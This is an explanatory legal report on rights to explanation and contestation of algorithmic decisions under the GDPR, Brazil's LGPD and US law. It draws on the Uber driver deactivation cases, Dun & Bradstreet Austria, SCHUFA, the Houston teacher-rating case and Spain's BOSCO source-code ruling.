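# Rights against algorithmic decisions and the institutions needed to use them

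## What it takes to use a right against an algorithmic decision

Banks, employers, online platforms and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, who qualifies for a benefit and whose account to close. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, even if a human signs it off. It is solely automated if no human had a real influence on the outcome. Laws in the European Union, Brazil and the United States give people some ways to respond to automated decisions. An access right lets a person learn that a decision was automated, what data the software used and how it reached the decision. A contestation right lets the person challenge the decision and receive an answer. Review is a second decision on the same case by someone with the power to change the first.

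Holding these rights is one thing and getting a wrong decision corrected is another. To get that far, a person must:

1. learn of the decision;
2. learn that software shaped it;
3. know that a right exists;
4. file a challenge;
5. reach a reviewer who can see the evidence; and
6. obtain a remedy that the other side carries out.

### Four blocked drivers

The ride-hailing company Uber sent four of its drivers individual messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. It told them the decision was final. Uber later explained that software called ERAF had looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team had then taken the final step. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, summarizes the court case.

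Learning of the decision was the easy part, since a driver who can no longer work through the app soon notices, but other refusals are less clear. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and scholars from several other countries apply national laws to a hypothetical case in which a government website blocks a restaurant owner's application for a bonus without explanation. In Germany, she can appeal only against an administrative act, a binding ruling by a public authority, and lawyers could dispute whether the on-screen message "You are not eligible for the bonus" is one.

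The drivers had more trouble seeing what part software had played. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged breach. Uber's general privacy notice did disclose that the company used automated decision-making to deactivate users for fraud, so a driver who had read it might have guessed that software was involved. French law requires public bodies to state in the decision itself that it rests on algorithmic processing, and since July 2020 a person can have a decision annulled if it lacks that statement.

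The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns on workers' data rights, also helped the drivers find the relevant law and file their case. People without such help face the obstacles that *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes for low-income Americans who want to dispute a government decision. Many cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little spare capacity, and the process involves confusing paperwork and hours away from work or caregiving.

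In March 2021 the drivers lost in an Amsterdam court. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, the deciding fact was that two employees of the risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. EU Law Analysis (2021), a blog on European law, points out that under Dutch civil procedure a court takes as established the statements that the other party does not contest. That rule is hard on people in the drivers' position, because only Uber could see how its risk team in Kraków handled fraud signals.

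The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023 and found for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained what its employees contributed to the decisions, and the judges found that the human checks were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court could not point to any case in which the risk team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The fourth driver lost because a personal interview before the deactivation made real human involvement plausible. That driver was also denied an explanation, because the court read the access right as covering only decisions that were solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading as too narrow.

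The winners were entitled to learn which factors had counted and, in aggregate, how heavily, in enough detail to understand the reasons for the decision. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a winning party's own account, adds that the only further information Uber had handed over was about the human checks that the appeal judges had already dismissed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, gives the same sums. Two and a half years after the first judgment, these drivers still lacked the explanation they needed to contest the decision.

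### The three legal systems

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Each member state has a data protection authority, a public regulator that enforces the law, and a person can complain to it or go to court as the Uber drivers did. Regulators share cases that cross borders. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its main establishment in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated and the CNIL cooperated. CNIL's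 *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts by automated decision. Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

Brazil passed its general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. Article 20 lets a person request review of a solely automated decision that affects his or her interests, including one that profiles the person as a worker, consumer or borrower. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, supervises the law and can fine controllers. People can petition the ANPD or sue, alone or in a collective action, so both the regulator and the courts shape the right.

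The United States has no general right against automated decisions, and a person's protection depends largely on who decides. Government must respect due process, the constitutional requirement to give notice and a fair chance to be heard before taking away a protected interest, such as a welfare benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 welfare case that Landau and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court held that the hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges overturn a federal agency's action if, for instance, it was arbitrary or lacked the support of substantial evidence. Neither rule binds a private company. An American turned down by a lender or a platform has to rely on statutes on particular subjects, such as credit or discrimination, on state law, or on the contract.

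### Older work on unused rights

Lawyers were writing about the gap between having a right and using it long before decisions were automated. *Law in Books and Law in Action*, a 1910 article by the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound, did not separate the gap between statutes and court decisions from the gap between legal doctrine and what happens in society. A symbolic human check opens the second kind of gap, because the statute remains in force but the driver is no better off.

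In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) identify where people drop out between an injury and a lawsuit. The first step is naming, when a person recognises an experience as injurious. The second is blaming, when the person attributes the injury to someone's fault and thinks that something might be done about it. The third is claiming, when the person asks that party for a remedy. A dispute exists once the other side rejects the claim, even if only by delay. Their example is the shipyard worker who installed insulation for ten years and took it for granted that he would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when such workers stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most people who drop out do so before any institution hears of the matter.

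Automated decisions make naming and blaming harder still. An applicant refused because of a faulty credit score may think the refusal was a fair judgment of their finances, and so never form a grievance. Felstiner and colleagues also suspected that reforms such as waived court fees and small claims courts mostly benefit people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and so may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce. If so, better appeal procedures will do little for people who never learn that software contributed to their refusal.

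Those who do file usually meet a more experienced opponent. Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* distinguishes one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who go often and can spread their costs and learn from case to case. A one-shotter's claim tends to be too large to gamble with, like a driver's livelihood, or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing, like a modest benefit. The repeat player writes the form contract, has specialists available and can risk losing an individual case. It can also settle cases that might produce an unfavourable rule and fight those likely to produce a good one, so that precedent comes to favour it. Galanter notes that the US Solicitor General took only a tenth of the government's appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. He called the essay speculative and acknowledged that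 one-shotters have an advantage too, since they can fight without fear of reprisal next time. In the Uber case, the company fits the description of a repeat player well, but the drivers were not typical one-shotters, because they were backed by a union with an interest in future cases.

Epp's *The Rights Revolution* (1998) compares the high courts of the United States, Britain, Canada and India. Epp argues that civil rights advanced in these countries because of a support structure for litigation, not because of activist judges. That structure consisted of advocacy groups, public enforcement agencies, money, lawyers within reach of ordinary people, and deliberate planning. In a smaller example from Estonia, people challenged a series of forest-felling permits, partly on the ground that artificial intelligence had made the decisions. Zußner and Wang attribute the large number of cases to support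 from a non-governmental organisation. The forestry authority turned out not to have used artificial intelligence, so claims with this kind of support can still be mistaken.

With support, people can also use their individual rights to build shared evidence. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a 2026 collective action over pay and the allocation of rides, in which a non-profit foundation is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The foundation's preliminary estimate of their losses uses ride data that it obtained through access requests. No single driver could have produced this estimate, though it is the claimant's own and Uber has every reason to contest it.

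### Counting challenges

Two ratios describe how people use these rights. The rate of use is the number of challenges divided by the number of decisions that people could have challenged. The reversal rate is the number of successful challenges divided by the number of challenges decided.

Courts and regulators can count the challenges that reach them, but calculating how often people use a right also requires knowing how many decisions they could have challenged. Controllers have that number in their own records and seldom publish it. If a regulator receives 1,000 complaints about credit decisions in a year, the rate of use is 5% if lenders made 20,000 decisions open to challenge, but 0.05% if they made two million. Nobody outside the lenders can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

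Even with that number, we would not know how many decisions were wrong. Felstiner and colleagues describe this difficulty for injuries in general. A researcher has to distinguish people who are injured and do not know it from people who are not injured, and asking them may change what they perceive. They also mention an easier case, in which an investigator finds home buyers with unfair loans by reading the loan documents. Wrong automated decisions could be found the same way if controllers kept good records and let someone inspect a sample. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the number of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flawed system. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that there are few errors or that people gave up early.

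In a hypothetical example, an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 applications. Of the people affected, 40% learn the reason, 25% of those file a challenge, 50% of those reach a reviewer who has the evidence, and 80% of those win. If the agency carries out every reversal, it corrects 400 decisions, or 4% of its errors.

| Stage | Share who pass | People left | Corrected if this share alone doubles | Corrected if everyone passes this stage |
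|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the reason | 40% | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| File a challenge | 25% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Reach a reviewer with the evidence | 50% | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Win | 80% | 400 | cannot double | 500 |

Doubling any of the first three shares doubles the number of corrections. The share who win is already 80%, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would add only 100 corrections, while persuading everyone who knows the reason to file would add 1,200. Yet outsiders see only the last stage. If the 500 challenges that never reach a properly informed reviewer lapse, the agency can report a reversal rate of 80%. If it formally rejects them, the rate is 40%. Neither rate includes the 9,000 people who never filed.

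Because the shares are multiplied together, the result is zero if any one of them is zero. A legislature could grant every applicant a hearing before an independent expert with full access to the file, but the right would correct no decisions if refusal letters gave no reasons and nobody filed a challenge. Outcomes can also change while the text of the law stays the same. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions were the same when the Uber drivers lost in 2021, when three of them won in April 2023, and when the court found that October that Uber had not obeyed the ruling.

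The table optimistically assumes that the extra people who pass a stage behave like those who passed it before. Someone who learns the reason only because the agency has improved its letters may also be less able to take a day off to file. The number of reviewers also matters. If the agency has staff to examine only 500 files properly, doubling the number of people who file leaves the corrections at 400 and lengthens the queue. How many files it can examine depends on its institutional capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, information and legal powers that an organisation needs to use or enforce a right. The agency also needs records, because if it has updated its model since the refusal and kept no copy of the old version, it cannot reproduce the decision, and even a willing reviewer has little to examine.

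## Access rights and the duty to explain a decision

The European Union, Brazil and the United States all give people some access to the reasons for a decision, but they differ on who must explain it, how detailed the explanation must be, and what happens when a company claims it is a trade secret.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR

Three articles of the GDPR impose nearly the same duty at different times. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must say at that point whether it makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 14 covers data that the controller obtained elsewhere, as a credit agency usually does, and normally gives it a month at most to inform the person. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person has to request the information, and the controller must ordinarily reply free of charge within a month. Researchers who send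 firms test requests often get late or incomplete replies. In all three cases the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

A notice under Article 13 cannot explain a particular decision, because the controller has not made one yet. A driver could not learn from Uber's general privacy notice, for example, why the software had flagged their account. Article 15 can apply after a decision, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it required an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and has no binding force of its own. The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for the national courts, settled the Article 15 question in February 2025.

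### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency owed her an explanation even though the operator had turned her down, because the Court had held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

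CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour.

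That ruling became final, so CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce it. The council refused on the ground that the agency had explained enough, although it had supplied nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out what exactly the agency must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
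- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor; and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

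The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data. The judges derived this from the purpose of the access right, since people need to understand the reasons for a solely automated decision to properly contest it or put their point of view under Article 22(3).

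The Court did not follow the expert on the formula. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller with a complicated model must still explain which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "you would have qualified if you had lived at your address for three more years". If the Vienna court confirms that the two assessments differed, the agency must explain the difference as well.

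Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because the interests must be weighed case by case, and a member state may not decide the outcome in advance. A controller that relies on a trade secret or the privacy of third parties to withhold information must now give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The result should not be a refusal of all information.

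This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it, but CK still cannot confirm for herself that an explanation is true. The Vienna judges had warned that the right would be useless if controllers could supply false information. The Court of Justice noted that Article 15 already lets a person see her data and credit profile, which helps her find wrong inputs but not a misdescribed calculation. The expert's list of other people's scores would have exposed such an error, but it would also have reduced their privacy somewhat. In practice, an authority or court with someone able to read the model has to check the explanation. This is also slow, since more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the Court of Justice's answer.

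### Criteria and procedures in Brazil

Article 20, paragraph 1, of the LGPD requires a controller to provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used for an automated decision. The wording is close to the European Court's "procedure and principles". Two broader articles support this duty. Article 9 entitles people to information about the processing of their data, including its purpose, its duration, the identity of the controller and any sharing with others. Article 18 lets them confirm that a controller holds data about them, see the data and have errors corrected. A person who suspects that a lender used an old debt would start with Article 18, but would need Article 20 to find out why the debt counted so heavily.

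The duty in paragraph 1 is subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. Brazilian law is weaker than the European rule here, because a controller that refuses to explain a decision does not have to submit the secret to anyone. Under paragraph 2 the ANPD may then audit the system, but only for discriminatory aspects, so an audit would not help someone who was turned down because of an arithmetical mistake. The person can still ask a judge to examine the claim of secrecy. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court on federal statutes, had made a similar distinction for credit scores before the LGPD existed. A 2015 summary of its case law entitles consumers to ask which personal information was used in the score and where it came from. The court treated the statistical method as a business secret.

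### Notice and disclosure in the United States

American law has no single access right, so a person has to combine several rules. The first is due process, which applies when government threatens a protected interest. *Goldberg v. Kelly* required timely notice of the reasons before an agency stopped welfare payments. In other settings, judges decide how much an agency must explain by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. A notice that gives only a score may fail this test if the score is likely to be wrong and the person cannot check it.

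The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. Requests can produce contracts, manuals and test reports, and they serve journalists and advocacy groups at least as well as the person affected by a decision. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government, which will often include a vendor's model. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Separate state laws cover state and city bodies.

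The Privacy Act of 1974 lets US citizens and permanent residents see the records that a federal agency files under their name or identifying number, and ask for corrections. They seldom learn from these records how the agency reached a decision. In 1988 Congress added a more specific rule for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find, for example, benefit claimants with undeclared income. An agency normally may not cut off a federal benefit because of a match until it has verified the information, told the person what it found and allowed time to contest it.

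If someone sues a federal agency over a decision, the agency has to produce the administrative record, the material it had before it when it decided. Judges assess the decision on that record and on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If the agency relied on a score and cannot document where it came from, the court may send the decision back. This can be the fullest disclosure available, but only people who have already sued receive it.

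In the private sector, the main comparable duty to explain covers credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. This adverse-action notice must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a company relying on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and to disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that hurt the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

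CK would probably have learned more from such a notice than she did in Vienna, and she would not have had to ask for it. The duty also applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so nobody has to prove that software acted alone. But an applicant who is given a reason such as "length of credit history" does not learn how much it mattered or how good the model is.

### The Houston teachers

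Schoolteachers in Houston had a protected interest in keeping their jobs, but the school district rated them partly by value-added scores they could not check. These scores estimate a teacher's effect by comparing growth in pupils' test results with the growth predicted by a statistical model. The software company SAS calculated them with its EVAAS system. A score between −1 and 1 meant that pupils had on average met the predicted growth, and a score below −2 meant that they had fallen substantially short. According to Education Week (2017), the scores counted for a significant part of evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. Courthouse News reports that the district had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

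SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district, so neither could verify the scores. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the procedural due process claim to go to trial. He found that the system posed a "realistic threat" to the teachers' protected interest in employment (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley reviews the court decision slamming VAM*).

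The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection with employing effective teachers. So a public employer could use a crude measure, but it could not safely dismiss people on a measure they had no way to check. Even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, failed to reproduce the scores. The judge did not think SAS had to give up its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body makes such decisions with an algorithm too secret for due process, the remedy is to end the policy.

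The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards. The ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court. The case never went to trial, and nobody established how many of the scores were wrong. The ruling made secrecy a problem for the public body that buys the software, which European trade-secret cases do only indirectly.

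### BOSCO and the source code

The Spanish government owned the program in the BOSCO case, so no vendor's secret was at stake. BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. The electricity company enters the applicant's data and must follow the result the program returns. If the result is a refusal, neither the company nor the applicant learns why. In November 2024, the Spanish data protection authority classified this as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

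In September 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, requested the program's technical specification, test results and source code. It relied on Spain's transparency law, which lets anyone request public information without giving a reason, rather than on the GDPR. The national transparency council granted everything except the code. The ministry then handed over a functional analysis describing what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. In 2021 a court of first instance ruled against Civio. It considered these documents enough to see how the system worked, and added that a refused applicant could always challenge the refusal. Civio lost again on appeal in 2024.

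Civio said it had already found two errors. The program refused widows the discount, and it demanded a form of consent from large families that the rules did not require. Civio found these errors without the code, which suggests that specifications and tests can reveal a good deal. But a specification describes what programmers were supposed to build, and a test covers only the situations someone thought of. Civio wanted the code to find out whether there were more errors.

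In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's highest ordinary court, ordered the government to provide BOSCO's source code. The judges accepted that the state held copyright in the program but gave this little weight, because copyright mainly protects a creator's investment in a market, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty. Conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking or a ban on other uses could reduce any remaining risk.

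The security argument was stronger. Government specialists had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and reach linked databases holding, among other things, records of disability and gender violence. The Tribunal Supremo did not dispute that publishing code makes weaknesses more serious, but replied that this is true of every program, so treating it as decisive would exempt all software from the transparency law. It added that outside scrutiny can also bring weaknesses to light early. In favor of disclosure, the court weighed the applicants' poverty, the lack of reasons in refusals, the repetition of an automated error in every similar case, and the absence of an independent body supervising such programs. It concluded that a functional explanation could not show exactly whether the program followed the regulations.

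Under the same ruling, the GDPR's right to the logic of a decision does not include a right to source code, which is consistent with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A formula would have done little to help CK understand one refusal, but Civio needed more detail than a plain-language summary gives to test whether the program followed the law.

The scope of the BOSCO ruling is debatable. Civio (2025) says that it applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The judges wrote more cautiously that transparency may "on occasion" require access to the code, after the interests in each case are weighed. A case over code owned by a private vendor, as in Houston, would be harder. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article, argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because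 both determine decisions in advance. The judges had rejected Civio's similar argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation, and agreed with the government that it was a tool. Civio won the case, but says in its management report that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

### Who can use which disclosure

People need different things from a disclosure depending on what they know and what powers they have.

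| Disclosure | Affected person | Independent expert | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software contributed to the refusal | Learns that there is something to challenge | Has nothing to test | Can annul a decision if the law required a notice and the agency gave none |
| List of factors with the person's data | Can spot wrong or outdated data | Can look for factors that should not be there | Can compare the factors with those the law permits |
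| Counterfactual | Learns what would have changed the result | Can map part of the system's behaviour, given many of them | Can see whether an unlawful factor tipped the case |
| Source code | Can rarely use it | Can find errors that affect everyone, given the data and parameters too | Needs an expert, but can order a confidential inspection |

Suppose a phone company requires 60 points. An applicant receives 8 for her neighbourhood, 10 for the time she has lived there, 12 for her age and 25 for her payment record, which makes 55. A list of these factors might show her that the credit agency has an old address on file. She can prove this mistake with a utility bill, and an expert reading only the code would never find it.

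A counterfactual might tell an applicant that three more years at the same address would have earned her the five points she lacked. It may be just as true that living in a better-rated neighbourhood would have earned them. The agency chooses which to disclose, and it can pick the first, which sounds like ordinary prudence, over the second, which might lead her to suspect discrimination. A court or regulator should ask for several counterfactuals, including one for each factor the law treats as sensitive.

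How much source code explains about a decision depends on the kind of program. People wrote BOSCO's rules from a published regulation, so an expert can check the code against the regulation line by line. In a system that learns from past data, the code mostly runs the model, and the learned parameters determine who passes. An expert with only the code would learn little about why the applicant got 55 points.

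### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many uses in hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and public benefits. The organisation must give the person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

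The main change in Article 86 is that the right to an explanation applies even when a human makes the decision. The fourth Uber driver got no explanation because an interview made real human involvement plausible, but Article 86 does not require a decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so Article 15 of the GDPR remains the basis for explanations of solely automated decisions. Article 86 also requires an AI system, and the Act's recitals exclude programs that merely execute rules written by people. It therefore probably does not cover BOSCO, and it might not cover Uber's rule-based fraud software.

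The starting date of Article 86 became less clear in 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that amendments delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the delay for Annex III uses at 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so on the better reading it kept the Act's general starting date and has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer or bank could object that the rules classifying systems as high-risk belong to the delayed chapter, so there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover until December 2027.

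Even if the right already applies, people will find it hard to use for now. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but that duty is among those that do not apply until December 2027.

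## Which automated decisions can be contested

An explanation helps only if the person can then get someone to reconsider the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to learn what part a high-risk system played, but not to demand a new decision. That requires a right to contest, which the EU, Brazil and the United States attach to different decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR covers serious decisions that software made alone. Brazil's Article 20 also requires that software decided alone, but the effect on the person can be much less serious. In the United States, due process applies whether or not a computer was involved, but only when the government makes the decision and the person stands to lose something the Constitution protects.

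### The conditions in Article 22

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the decision is solely automated, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, a decision may include a "measure", and the recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A legal effect is a change in the person's legal position, such as the end of a contract or the loss of a benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities consider whether the decision could seriously affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. Refusing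 someone credit, a job or a university place would normally qualify, while showing them one advertisement instead of another normally would not.

Even when all three conditions hold, the controller may go ahead if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

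Most of the argument is about what counts as "necessary". The authorities do not consider automation necessary if the controller has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same result. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. A phone company deciding on a €10 contract would find it harder to show that it needs software, since a clerk could make the decision. Consent must be freely given, so it is also a weak basis when an applicant has no other way to get a loan and therefore has little choice.

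Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not apply when the controller relies on a law. The person then has whatever safeguards that law provides, so a refused benefit claimant may have to use the ordinary appeal under national administrative law. Paragraph 4 adds that a controller may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, for these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law.

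The right to contest therefore applies to automated decisions that the GDPR permits. If no exception applies, the controller should not have automated the decision, and the person can ask a regulator or a court to stop it.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids anything before someone objects. Its first paragraph gives people a "right not to be subject" to these decisions, and it appears among rights that a person has to exercise, such as access and erasure. Some concluded that a controller could automate freely until somebody complained. They could also point to the EU's directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR. It tells member states to prohibit such decisions, which suggests that the legislators wrote a prohibition when they wanted one. Others replied that the exceptions make little sense on this reading, because a controller would not need explicit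 consent in advance if it could decide first and wait for an objection.

Whether the rule is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke matters most to those who do not know that software made the decision, because they would not know to invoke a right. Under a prohibition, the controller has to identify an exception before it runs the software, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. The Court of Justice interpreted the rule as a prohibition in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

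### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. In case C-634/21, a lender turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to lend. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a solely automated decision.

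The Court took the three conditions in turn:

1. It read "decision" broadly, relying partly on the word "measure" in recital 71, and held that the term can include calculating a probability of repayment.
2. The calculation was profiling, which nobody disputed, and so was automated processing.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score at least affected the applicant significantly.

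A score is a decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, as SCHUFA argued, two companies could escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The score would fall outside the article, so the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The bank could not give one either, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

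After finding that there was a decision, the Court held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person does not invoke it. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception. Germany had a statutory provision on credit scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the Wiesbaden court to check. An agency might try the contract exception instead. Because that exception refers to a contract with "a" data controller, the agency could argue that the person's contract with the lender is enough.

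It remains unsettled how strongly a lender must rely on a score before an applicant can contest the score itself. The question is easy when a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. It is much less clear when a bank refuses six in ten applicants with a low score and lends to the rest after looking at their income, and only the bank has those figures. OQ can contest the score with SCHUFA, but SCHUFA cannot grant a loan. Someone who wins against the agency must still go back to the lender with a better score, and may by then face a worse interest rate.

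### The scope of Brazil's Article 20

Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions that a controller makes solely on the basis of automated processing of personal data and that affect the person's interests. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

A Brazilian who is offered a lower credit limit can request a review without proving that the lower limit affects them as seriously as a legal effect would. Credit scoring is also more clearly covered than it was in Germany, because the Brazilian statute names decisions about a credit profile. The law lists no exceptions, so a controller cannot refuse a review because the person consented or the contract required automation.

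The LGPD, however, lets a Brazilian controller automate any decision as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. The controller has to review a decision only when the person asks, and since 2019 the law has not expressly required a human to do the review. This matches the weaker reading of the GDPR's Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected, but it covers a wider range of decisions. It does little for someone who does not know that software made the decision. The LGPD also does not apply to processing solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, so a person flagged by police software cannot rely on Article 20.

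### Protected interests and state action in the United States

An American who challenges a decision on due process grounds must first show that the government made it. Private action seldom counts, even if a state has authorised it. *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999) concerned a Pennsylvania law that allowed private insurers to withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while reviewers considered whether the treatment was reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the insurers' decision to withhold payment was not state action. The same reasoning would make it hard to bring a constitutional challenge against a private insurer that uses software to select claims for refusal.

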